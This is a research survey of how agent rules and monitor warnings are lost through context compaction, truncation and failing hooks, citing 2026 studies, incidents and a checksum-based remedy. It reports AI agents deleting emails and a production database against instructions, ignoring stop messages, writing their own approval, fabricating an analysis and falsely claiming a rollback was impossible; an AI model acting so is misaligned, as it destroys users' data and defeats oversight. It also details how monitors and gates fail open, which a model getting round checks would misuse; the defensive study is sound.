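*Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared the paths that agents took and found that in 40.3% of runs, corrupted information sent them on a substantially different path but they still reached the right answer. In another 15.3%, the run looked normal but the answer was wrong. An alarm that reacts to unusual behaviour would therefore have gone off in many harmless runs and missed these wrong answers.

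Zhou and colleagues also found errors in successful runs. In one group of tests with faults, the flat layout completed every task, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent had accepted evidence it should have rejected. The second route still made the final result correct, which hid the mistake.

If agents treated damaged advisories this way, a company could lose messages for months without knowing it. An agent might receive half of the backup advisory, look up the migration's status itself, and correctly leave the backups alone. Its operators would not learn that a length cap had cut the message, and the same cap might later cut a warning that the agent could not reconstruct.

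Warning agents that tool results might be unreliable seems to help only a little. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), the gains from such a warning were small compared with the damage from persistently misleading results. The researchers also tried asking the tool repeatedly and discarding inconsistent replies. With one small model, this caught nearly all of the corrupted results but improved performance little, because the model then had to answer without the tool, which it did poorly. An agent that discarded a damaged advisory would likewise fall back on whatever it does without one, which differed greatly between models in Hu's tests.

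### From damaged evidence to damaged warnings

Most of these experiments score agents on whether they completed the task, so a cautious agent can appear to have failed. In one run by Iannillo and colleagues, an agent found that its map search was unavailable, said so, and offered to try something else, but scored 0 on every measure. In another, an agent converted units from memory without calling the tool it was supposed to use, and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. If the unavailable tool had been a check on whether the migration was verified, the agent would have been right to stop and report the problem.

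The 80.2% failure rate that Zhou and colleagues measured also doesn't show how often damaged messages would be dangerous. The dangerous share could be lower, because some of the failures were runs that halted after a message went missing, and halting is a good outcome for an agent that is about to delete backups. It could also be higher, because a completed task can hide harm.

An agent that notices a gap also has less reason to look for the rest of a warning than for the rest of its evidence. Evidence helps it finish its task, while a warning hinders the task and usually isn't needed to finish it. Recovery rates from tests with damaged evidence may therefore overstate how often agents would recover damaged warnings.

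Nobody appears to have published a direct test of damaged warnings, but separate studies contain the parts needed for one. *AgentAbstain* (2026) scores whether agents hold back when they discover something like a "DO NOT DELETE" tag, and *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) scores whether they stop when a monitor or reviewer interrupts them, but both use intact signals. *EAST* (2026) injects faults into simulations of robots and other physical systems and judges the result against safety requirements instead of task success. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* comes closest to testing a missing warning, because its control runs had no notice at all, but it did not test a partial one.

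In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed a guardrail's verdict to "pass" in 25 runs and introduced nine other kinds of fault in 225 more. They then gave the logs to five language models and asked what had gone wrong. Even with three guesses, no model identified the forged verdict in more than one of the 25 runs, and the usual answer was that there had been no fault. Logs from a matching normal run did not help, because a forged "pass" looks the same as a genuine one. The study tested how well models diagnose a fault afterwards, and the damaged message was a gate's decision, not advice to an agent. But it suggests that investigators would have trouble telling from the logs that a monitor's message had been altered.

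Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, measured whether agents stop, though they changed where a message appeared and left its content intact. Their agents called a tool that failed in a way no retry could fix, such as denied access, so the right response was to stop and tell the user. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 95% of cases when the error stayed in the tool's reply. The researchers also tried deleting the failed call from the conversation and adding a note to the user's earlier message that described the failure and said retrying would not help. The model then stopped in only 2% of cases. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time.

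Stronger wording made no difference for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. With the failed call deleted, it ignored "Do not call any tool again" in all 60 trials, but it stopped in 59 of 60 when the instruction came in a new message after the failed call. Without these two Llama models, the average difference between the two ways of delivering the note almost disappeared. For some models, an undamaged instruction to stop can fail because of its position or because the surrounding text is missing, as may happen when context compaction removes older exchanges. An experiment with damaged advisories would have to keep the position and surrounding text the same in the clean and damaged runs. Otherwise, researchers could mistake an effect of placement for an effect of damage.

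## Experiments in which summarising removes a rule

Context compaction removes text from an agent's context in everyday use, without anyone injecting a fault. Researchers have measured how often a summary omits a rule and how often the agent then breaks it. The rules in these experiments come from users and operators, not from a monitor, but a monitor's advisory in the same conversation is summarised in the same way.

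### How a summary keeps the task and loses the restriction

In context compaction, the model doing the work usually also writes the summary that replaces the conversation. Afterwards, the agent can still reread its files, but it loses any rule that existed only in the conversation unless the summary repeats it.

The instructions for writing the summary are mostly about continuing the work. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's published prompt, which tells the model to include anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) prints the Codex prompt in full. That prompt does tell the model to include constraints, but its stated aim is to help the next model "seamlessly continue the work". A model can continue from a summary that covers what is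 finished and what comes next, even if the summary leaves out what the model must not do.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an operator asked an agent to inspect a failed software release and plan a rollback to the previous version. The agent was not to carry out the rollback, and if a trial check failed, it had to report the failure and wait for the release owner. The check failed, and the software then replaced the conversation with a summary. The summary gave the objective as recovering the live service, mentioned the failed check and included the statement that "a direct rollback target is available", but it left out the prohibition. The agent's next action was to roll back the live system. When the summary also contained the prohibition, the same model asked the release owner for permission.

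The summary without the rule gives a goal, an obstacle and a way forward in complete sentences, so it shows no sign that anything is missing. It also widens the task from preparing a plan to recovering the service. In the backups example, an equivalent summary might read "Finish the migration. The disk is nearly full, and the old backups take up most of it." This is accurate, but it makes deleting the backups the obvious next step. An agent might question a warning that stops at "until", but nothing in this summary would prompt it to ask.

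Ying and colleagues deliberately left a rule out of the summaries, so their study measures what agents do without the rule, not how often summarising removes it. In ten kinds of routine work, such as issuing refunds and granting access, five models broke the missing rule in 62% of 250 runs. The rate ranged from 30% for hy4-preview to 92% for MiniMax-M2.7. No model broke a rule when it could see the full instructions. For four of the ten kinds of work, the researchers also tested a summary that kept the rule. They found no violations with that summary, compared with 87% for the one without the rule. Those four had the highest violation rates in the main test, so 62% is the fairer estimate of how often agents break a missing rule. But the comparison does show that, in those four kinds of work, shortening the conversation caused no violations when the summary kept the rule.

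### Seven models and nine rules

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, let models write the summaries. Each session opens with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Ordinary work follows, and then a request whose obvious solution would break the rule. A program checks the agent's final tool call, for example by reading the recipient's address. Chen ran nine such tasks three times on each of seven models, so each percentage for a single model comes from 27 runs.

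| Model | Violations with the rule visible | After compaction | With no rule ever given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 59% | 37% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 30% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 4% | 63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| All seven | 0% | 30% | 47% |

The last column shows how the models behave when they are never given the rule. If every summary lost the rule and changed nothing else, the violation rate after compaction would be close to that 47%. It was 30% because some summaries kept the rule. In a larger test of five of the models, compaction raised the violation rate by 37 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 31 to 43.

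DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule more often after compaction than when they had never been given it. Chen suggests that the summary makes the task look like normal business while leaving out the rule. But the differences were six runs and three runs out of 27, so chance could explain both. It is safer to conclude that the rule, which both models had always obeyed before compaction, did not measurably reduce violations afterwards.

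Three language models voted on whether the summary still contained the rule in 81 of the compacted sessions. The agent never broke the rule in the 18 sessions where it was judged present, but broke it in 40% of the other 63. One of the three models judged the rule missing from every summary, so a rule counted as present only if the other two agreed that it was.

A long conversation could also make a model neglect a rule that is still there. To separate this cause from the loss of the rule, Chen gave GLM-5.1 an uncompressed conversation of 5,900 tokens, and the model never broke the rule. When it was given a summary that omitted the rule, the model broke the rule in 60% of runs. Violations returned to 0% when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, so the missing rule was clearly the cause in this test. The test covered one model and a fairly short conversation, and models may still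 neglect visible rules in much longer ones.

GLM-5.1 had a perfect score in the main test because its own summaries kept the rules. Chen showed this by having one model write the summary and another act on it, with 15 runs for each pair:

| Summary written by | Violations by DeepSeek | Violations by GLM | Violations by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
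| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failures. The first row suggests that the agent matters too, since violations fell from 93% to 33% when Claude acted on DeepSeek's summaries. Still, no agent was safe with a poor summary. A company could therefore make its agent less safe by switching to a cheaper model for summaries, even without changing the agent. Other software can have the same effect. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 14 of 20 runs with LangMem, an off-the-shelf summarising component.

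### System messages, user messages and tool results

Chen also delivered the same rule by four routes to three of the models, using five tasks, and measured how much compaction increased violations:

| Where the rule was | Increase in violations |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| User message | 50 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| Tool result | 33 points |

The system message is the block of standing instructions that software places ahead of the conversation. Its result is zero because the software copies that block unchanged into the new conversation, so the summariser never rewrites it. The result therefore doesn't show that models respect system messages more. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) uses the same arrangement, keeping the system message and the first task instruction word for word and compressing the rest.

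A monitor's advisory usually lacks this protection, because tool results and text from hooks are part of the conversation that the software compresses. The system message is written before the session starts, so it can't contain a warning about a disk that filled up an hour later unless the software rewrites it. The increase was smaller for tool results than for user messages, but a test with three models and five tasks is too small a basis for recommending one over the other.

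Some software also clears old tool results, but not user messages, without using a model to decide what matters. One method in *Beyond Token Savings* keeps the three most recent clearable tool results and replaces older ones with short placeholders. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests a version that keeps roughly the latest 40,000 tokens of tool output and marks the rest "[Old tool result content cleared]". If the monitor had attached the backup advisory to a disk check, a few more tool calls could cause it to be cleared. The agent could see from the placeholder that something was missing, but not that it was a warning. Rerunning the disk check would return the disk figures, but not necessarily the monitor's message.

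An advisory's chance of surviving compaction also depends on when it arrives. In tool-use sessions, Wang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle of the conversation and 80% from the last user message. A recent advisory is therefore more likely than an old one to survive the next compaction, but by the one after that it will be old text too.

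### An inbox test and the 17% average

Wang and colleagues modelled another experiment on a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's real emails. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The software did not block deletions. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software summarised it, and a scripted user told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion.

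The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. The rule was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It did so in only two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%). The effective sample is smaller than 100, because the researchers continued each of 20 original sessions with five phrasings of "keep going".

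Restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. Restoring the rule worked better in the experiments by Chen and by Ying and colleagues, where it ended the violations. One possible reason for the difference is that a summary can turn a request for suggestions into a task of deleting spam, which the restated rule contradicts. The agent had also lost the record of its own earlier restraint. If warnings behave similarly, a monitor that repeats its advisory after each compaction would reduce the danger but not remove it.

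In their main study, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 rules, one at a time, into long conversations of three kinds (chat, tool use and research), compressed each conversation, and had GPT-5.4 check whether the rule was still there. On average, 17% of the rules survived.

The 17% average covers eight methods with very different results. Two of them don't write a summary and kept almost nothing. One keeps only the last five turns. The other, LLMLingua-2, deletes individual words, which can include negations. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) report that it dropped the "never" from "Never prescribe" when shortening a note about a penicillin allergy. Without these two methods, the average is about 23%. GPT-5.4-mini, using a prompt with a section for constraints, kept 98% of rules in research sessions but only 7% in chats. The chats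 were also artificial, since the researchers made each one by joining over a hundred separate conversations. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular agent. But inserted rules and joined-up chats don't fully explain the low retention, because no method kept more than 29% of 126 rules that people had written in real software issues.

Longer conversations made the losses worse. In tool-use sessions, retention reached about 90% when the conversation was 10,000 tokens long. At 100,000 tokens, the best open-weight model kept 36%. Its summaries grew only from 533 to 631 tokens, so they had to cover ten times as much material in about the same space.

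Putting "This is an important constraint:" in front of a rule raised retention in tool-use sessions from 24% to 38% with one prompt and from 9% to 22% with another. Telling the summariser to preserve every lasting rule also helped, but in chats two models still kept only 25% and 38% of the rules. Chen then tested storing rules outside the summary, as did Wang and colleagues.

### Long tasks with many summaries

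An agent that works for hours may go through dozens of compactions. Salle and colleagues studied this in October 2026 with agents that had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. The first message contained three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. At each compaction, OpenCode, the open-source software running the agents, replaced the whole conversation, including that first message, with a summary. The prompt used to generate the summary asked for constraints that should persist.

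On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a lost rule is unlikely to return. Part of the increase is probably because the models that compacted most often supply most of the data on later summaries, and those models also lost the most rules. Averaged over all its summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

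Task scores barely reflected this. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the software compacted early and often or late and rarely. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules were not in those files.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, far more than in the tests by Wang and colleagues. A second judge put the figure at about 75%. The summaries dropped 6% of requirements for what to build, 36% of instructions on how to work, and 37% of limits on what to change or touch. A required feature usually leaves traces in the code and the plan, but an agent that leaves a file alone as told has nothing to report about it. The backup advisory is one of these limits, so its chance of surviving a summary is probably lower than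 81%.

### Why local rules suffer more than trained norms

Chen's nine tasks include five rules that an organisation might choose for itself and four that most models follow without instructions. Compaction affected them very differently:

| Rule | Type | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Local | 67 points |
| Do not email people outside the company | Local | 62 points |
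| Do not send status reports by email | Local | 43 points |
| Do not spend more than $100 | Local | 43 points |
| Deploy only in one named region | Local | 33 points |
| Do not delete production data | Trained norm | 14 points |
| Do not read a private login key | Trained norm | 10 points |
| Do not disclose a customer's social security number | Trained norm | 0 points |
| Do not switch off audit logging | Trained norm | 0 points |

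The average increase was 50 points for local rules and 6 for trained norms. A model learns during training to refuse requests for someone's social security number, and a summary can't remove that training. But a $150 purchase is normal and helpful unless the agent knows about the $100 limit, which exists only in the context window. A developer who tests compaction only with obviously dangerous requests will therefore find few problems and may wrongly conclude that the organisation's own rules are also safe.

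The backup advisory falls between the two types. Models may hesitate to destroy data even without a warning, but old backups on a full disk look disposable, and only a local fact, the unverified migration, makes deleting them dangerous. Ying and colleagues tested a similar case, in which an agent moving a dataset could permanently delete the recovery copy. It did so in 12 of 200 runs. In only 50 of the 200 was the rule missing and the agent able to delete the copy, so the rate under those conditions was at most 24%, compared with 62% across the ten other kinds of work.

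### What harsh test conditions do to the numbers

Some of these experiments compress text heavily. When Chen cut the maximum summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of rules kept in the summary fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Few designers would choose a 15-word summary, so the 300-word results are probably closer to normal use.

Zerhoudi and colleagues applied the prompt behind Claude Code's compaction command to 20 real sets of agent instructions. After one round, 53% of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds, 10% did. But each round had to halve the text, and the researchers cut off anything over the limit before scoring. Five halvings leave about 3% of the original text, so a larger share of the rules survived than of the text as a whole. An ordinary agent adds new work between compactions, so its summary doesn't have to halve each time.

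Scoring can also overcount preserved rules. When people checked a sample of the results, they judged that 28% of the rules the automatic test had counted as preserved were weaker, mostly because they had lost a qualifier.

The timing of the final request probably has a larger effect. A lost rule causes harm only if the agent later gets a chance to break it and does so. Chen gave agents that chance in every session, immediately after compaction. Ying and colleagues varied the opportunity, and no agent did anything unauthorised when the forbidden tool was unavailable, even with the rule missing.

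Salle and colleagues let opportunities to break a rule arise naturally. In the program-rebuilding tasks, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) where the summary had dropped it, and in three of 1,040 (0.3%) where the summary had kept it. In the real coding sessions, half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. Agents broke seven of the 24 that did (29%), compared with 26 of the 137 kept constraints that became relevant again (19%). Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Overall, fewer than 3% of the users' constraints were dropped and then broken.

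Losing a monitor's advisory is probably riskier than those figures suggest. Users often state rules in case they become relevant, but a monitor sends a warning because the agent seems about to do something harmful. If compaction removes the backup advisory while the disk is still filling up, the agent has a reason and an opportunity to delete the backups, much as in the harsher experiments.

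## What reports from deployed systems show

Wang and colleagues based their inbox experiment on an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, Director of Alignment at Meta, had given OpenClaw access to her email, and it began deleting her messages. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people control through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Incident reports like hers describe agents doing work with real consequences, but they seldom include the exact text in the agent's context when it acted, which makes the cause hard to establish.

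### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

On his blog, Willison (2026) quotes Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. Yue had told the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on what she called her "toy inbox", but her real inbox was far larger. She wrote that its size triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

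In the screenshot, the agent is running commands to delete emails in bulk. A comment in one command reads "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

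The screenshot shows the deletion commands and the stop messages. The compaction is Yue's explanation, and neither the screenshot nor the quoted posts include the summary that would confirm it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that before the incident she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. A leftover instruction could also have encouraged the agent to act on its own.

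Her explanation is still plausible. In the laboratory version, agents deleted emails only after compaction. Anthropic also documents the same weakness in its own product. Claude Code's auto mode treats a limit such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions. But Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says the model that approves actions rereads such limits from the conversation at each check, so a limit "can be lost" if compaction removes the message that stated it.

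Compaction is a weaker explanation for the ignored stop messages, because Yue sent them while the deletion was under way. OpenClaw may have held them back until the agent finished its run of commands, or the model may have read them and continued. OpenClaw needs a way to interrupt the agent if it held the messages back, but faster delivery would not have helped if the model read them and continued anyway.

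### The Replit database deletion

An agent can also break a rule that has not been truncated or lost. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Lemkin announced the deletion on X on 18 July.

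*Authorization you build*, a set of lecture notes from UT Austin, adds that Lemkin had repeated the freeze instruction. The agent lost records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. According to the notes, the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still change the live database because one credential gave access to both it and the development database.

None of these reports contains evidence that anything damaged the instruction. The instruction was repeated, so an accidental loss is less likely, but it is still possible because the reports don't include the agent's full context. If an agent deletes backups after a monitor's warning, the deletion alone is not enough to conclude that the warning was lost.

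The agent's own explanation is also weak evidence. In screenshots described by SFist (2025), it called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked" and disregarded an instruction to show all changes first. But Tom's Hardware quotes Lemkin asking the agent to confirm that it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". A model can write a confession that fits such a question whether or not the rule was in its context when it deleted the database.

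At least one of the agent's statements was false. It told Lemkin that the database could not be rolled back, but the restore worked. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that included database changes.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) covers 22 incidents in a single deployed system between 9 April and 2 June 2026. Wu, an independent researcher, runs the system, a personal assistant built on OpenClaw with about 40 scheduled jobs and models from eight providers. In each incident, the system was failing while all its automated indicators looked normal.

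Wu investigated every incident by the same procedure, which required a full diagram of the causes before any repair. The investigation had to identify what set off the failure, what spread it and what hid it. Wu then sorted the incidents by how the error had escaped notice:

| Category | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the operating environment | 1 | A safeguard failed because a standard command was missing on the Mac |
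| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in the wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Errors swallowed or stripped of their cause | 5 | 67 automated checks ran empty code for months and counted as passed |
| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned an error message into a news analysis |
| Skipped steps and blocked diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

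The fabricated news analysis began with a single malformed character in text collected from the web:

1. The character interrupted a program that was writing a request to a model, so the request was cut short.
2. The receiving software rejected the incomplete request with an "HTTP Error 400" message.
3. A logging mistake sent that message into the file where the next model expected to find research notes.
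4. The next model, which had instructions to look for connections between topics, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.
5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The software detected the truncation at step 2, but the error message then reached a model as ordinary content. Sending diagnostic messages to a separate output accounted for most of the repair. A checksum on a monitor's advisory could fail in the same way if the software reports "message damaged" where the agent expects data.

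In another incident, a watchdog program, which checks that other programs are working, sent the user an actual alert, and the software saved it in the chat history as an ordinary assistant message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about system design. The model replied that it had received a "system alert follow-up task" and told the user to change a security setting on the Mac. The saved alert had kept its wording but lost the label that identified it as an alert for a person.

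Wu's system now tags alerts and removes them before the model reads the conversation. That works for messages meant for people, but it would also delete an advisory meant for the agent.

Alerts to people also lost information or never arrived. For two days, an evening digest failed with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because a backup provider's free quota had run out. The provider's reply included this explanation, but three programs handled the error in turn and lost the explanation. In a separate nine-hour outage, three alarms failed independently: a quiet-hours filter suppressed one, another wrote to a log without notifying anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking.

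In the same study, listing known failures was useful for preventing repeats but almost useless against new kinds. Wu checked whether the system's audit, as it stood before each of the first 15 incidents, would have caught that incident. It would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, the cause belonged to a category the audit had never covered. The checks added afterwards would prevent 13 of the 15 from happening again.

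People reading the system's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. The 4,286 automated tests caught almost none, partly because a failure that a test catches never becomes silent and so isn't in the study. Wu and Claude classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and Claude had also helped build the system and draft the paper. Other researchers might classify some incidents differently, but that wouldn't change the step-by-step accounts of them.

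### A missing dialog that acted as approval

A system that asks for permission needs a rule for when nobody can answer. The developers of ConnectOnion, software for running AI agents, found that their rule was wrong. Their report, *No Dialog Is Not Approval*, describes asking an agent to write a test file outside its project folder. The agent was running in automatic mode from the command line, with no browser or other way to ask a person, and it wrote the file without asking. In the chat interface, the same operation was correctly denied.

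The policy could return "allow", "deny" or "ask". Because "ask" opened a dialog, an old shortcut made the software skip the whole policy when no dialog was possible. This meant it also skipped denials, which required no answer.

The developers now apply the same policy everywhere and turn "ask" into "deny" when nobody can answer. They decided against denying everything in such runs because automatic mode exists to do routine work unattended. An agent can still edit files inside its project but cannot write outside it. The general rule in the UT Austin notes is never to treat "operator unavailable" as implied permission.

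The ConnectOnion case involves a gate, so the agent had no warning to misread. The equivalent failure for a monitor that only gives warnings would be one that works in the chat interface but never starts in a scheduled overnight run, when nobody is watching either.

### What Claude Code and Codex do when a check fails

Claude Code and Codex both let users attach their own hooks, and both can have a model approve risky actions in place of a person. The documented defaults differ more between these two kinds of check than between the two products:

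| What goes wrong | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| A user's hook crashes before a tool call | The call continues to the normal permission checks | Not specified |
| The hook times out | The call continues to the normal permission checks | Not specified |
| The hook returns unsupported or invalid output | The call continues to the normal permission checks | The tool call continues and the user sees an error |
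| The approving model times out | The action is not approved | Probably denied |

In Claude Code, the effect of a failed hook depends on the permission mode. In manual mode, a person still sees a prompt before most risky commands. In auto mode, the approving model still reviews them. In the mode that bypasses permissions, almost no other check remains. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* warns users not to rely on a stalled hook to block a call. If a hook hands its decision to a background process and exits, a "deny" that arrives after Claude Code has stopped reading does not block the call either.

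Some hooks, however, block the call when they fail. A hook that a developer builds into a program with Anthropic's Agent SDK blocks the call if the hook times out. On Windows, a failed hook can also block the call if Git Bash, a common command-line tool, is missing. Unless the user has explicitly set the hook to block on failure, installing Git Bash later removes that protection, and a missing verdict may no longer mean that the call was blocked.

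Codex has a similar problem with messages that arrive intact. A hook that runs before a tool call can return "deny" to block the call. But according to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex doesn't yet support "ask" or "continue: false" at that point. If a hook returns either one, Codex marks the hook as failed, reports the error and continues with the tool call. A monitor's clear request to stop could therefore have no effect because it used an unsupported value. For hooks that answer approval requests, some unsupported fields cause a refusal instead.

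OpenAI gives Codex hooks a default time limit of 600 seconds but does not specify what happens to the tool call when a hook exceeds it. Anyone relying on a hook to block tool calls would have to test this by deliberately making the hook crash and stall.

The approving models have more cautious defaults. If Claude Code's approving model is unavailable, times out or returns an unreadable answer, the action is not automatically approved. According to Anthropic, Claude Code usually denies it and gives the agent the reason. If the conversation is too long for the model to check, Claude Code may prompt a person instead. In one version, where the server does the reviewing, the agent's turn stops after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

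In Codex, a reviewing agent can decide whether to allow actions that would reach outside the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the main agent works. OpenAI's *Auto-review* distinguishes timeouts from denials but does not explicitly state that a timed-out action is blocked. A flowchart in Vaughan's *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026) shows a timeout leading to "Fail closed: deny", but this is a third party's account of an earlier version, so it is weaker evidence than official documentation.

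After an explicit denial, Codex instructs the main agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround. After a timeout, it tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. This is accurate, but it may leave an agent more likely to look for another route than a refusal would.

Companies have a reason to let actions continue when a hook fails, since many hooks only format code or send notifications, and a broken one would otherwise stop all work. But a crash in Claude Code does not show whether the hook was there to tidy files or protect backups, so the user has to choose the stricter setting in advance.

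### Why incident reports give no failure rate

A documented incident proves that a failure can happen outside a laboratory, and a detailed account can explain how it happened. Such reports can't show how often the failure happens, because nobody counts the uneventful runs. Yue's post spread after an agent deleted real emails, but nobody would have reported an agent that lost the same rule and had no reason to delete anything.

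Wu's study reduces this selection by including small failures as well as dramatic ones, but it does not count all the occasions on which something could have failed. It also leaves out failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study. Wu explicitly does not claim that the frequencies apply to other systems.

Benchmark studies can give the total number of runs. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs across seven agent frameworks. But those runs came from two sets of security tasks, and the failures were security problems that standard checks had missed, so dividing 170 by 1,030 would not give the rate at which deployed agents lose warnings. The mix of faults that Iannillo and colleagues drew from discussion threads does not give that rate either.

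Investigators need better records than screenshots and the agent's apology to establish the cause of a single incident. Wu recommends that every report state how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. A report of a suspected lost warning should also include the message as the monitor sent it and the agent's full context just before the harmful action. In Yue's case, the summary written during compaction would show whether her rule was included, and a log of the model's inputs would show whether "STOP OPENCLAW" reached the model before the next deletion.

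## Fixed codes, checks and separately stored rules as a remedy

Better logs help investigators after an agent has deleted something. To prevent the deletion, a designer can replace the backup advisory with a message that ordinary code can check, or store the rule where it cannot be lost in a summary. How much either measure helps depends mostly on whether a program or a language model acts on the message.

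### The backup advisory in six fields

A structured version of the advisory might look like this:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | monitor-1 | Identifies the monitor |
| Restriction | HOLD | One of PROCEED, CAUTION, HOLD and STOP |
| Target | delete old_db_backups | The action and the files it affects |
| Sequence number | 118 | Goes up by one with each message |
| Expiry time | 14:05:30 | The receiver ignores the message after this |
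| Checksum | A number computed from the other five fields | Reveals any change to them |

Truncation can remove the condition "until the migration has been verified" from the original sentence. The structured message has no condition. Instead, the monitor sends HOLD every ten seconds until it has recorded the migration as verified, and then starts sending PROCEED. The receiving program allows the deletion only while it has a valid, unexpired PROCEED for that target, so it blocks deletion of the backups if it receives CAUTION, HOLD, STOP or no message.

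Expiry has to restrict what the agent can do. If a HOLD stopped blocking the deletion when it expired, the agent could delete the backups once the monitor's next few messages were lost. Here an expired message of any kind leaves the program without a PROCEED, so the backups stay.

The receiver recomputes the checksum and discards the message if the result differs. A fault that changes HOLD to PROCEED therefore produces an invalid message instead of a false permission, and the same check covers all six loosening substitutions among the four codes. With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly scrambled message has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing. The checksum has to cover the target as well as the code, or a fault could turn permission to delete temporary files into permission to delete the backups. A checksum doesn't stop a deliberate forger, who can compute a new one, so a channel open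 to attackers also needs an authentication code based on a secret key.

### What each check detects

Engineers who send safety messages between trains or factory machines work from a short list of errors. *EN 50159:2026* (2026), a European railway standard, mentions dozens of possible causes in its draft text, from broken wires and lightning to maintenance mistakes. But it sorts their effects on a message into only seven kinds: repetition, deletion, insertion, re-sequencing, corruption, delay and masquerade, in which a false message imitates a genuine one. A designer who has a response to each effect doesn't need to list every cause in advance, which would be impossible.

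The OPC Foundation publishes a safety specification for OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between industrial machines. It adds an eighth error, a message that reaches the wrong receiver, and assigns at least one check to each. Applied to the backups, its table looks like this:

| Error | Example | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | HOLD becomes PROCEED, or the end of the message is missing | Checksum |
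| Repetition | An hour-old PROCEED arrives a second time | Sequence number, timer |
| Wrong order | A PROCEED sent before a HOLD arrives after it | Sequence number |
| Loss | A HOLD never arrives | Sequence number, timer |
| Delay | A PROCEED arrives ten minutes late | Timer |
| Insertion | A stray PROCEED appears that the monitor did not send | Sequence number |
| Masquerade | A line in a log imitates a PROCEED | Sequence number, sender, checksum |
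| Wrong address | A PROCEED from the test system's monitor reaches the live agent | Sender |

Truncation counts as corruption, since a message without its last field has no checksum to compare. Replay, the reuse of an old message, counts as repetition.

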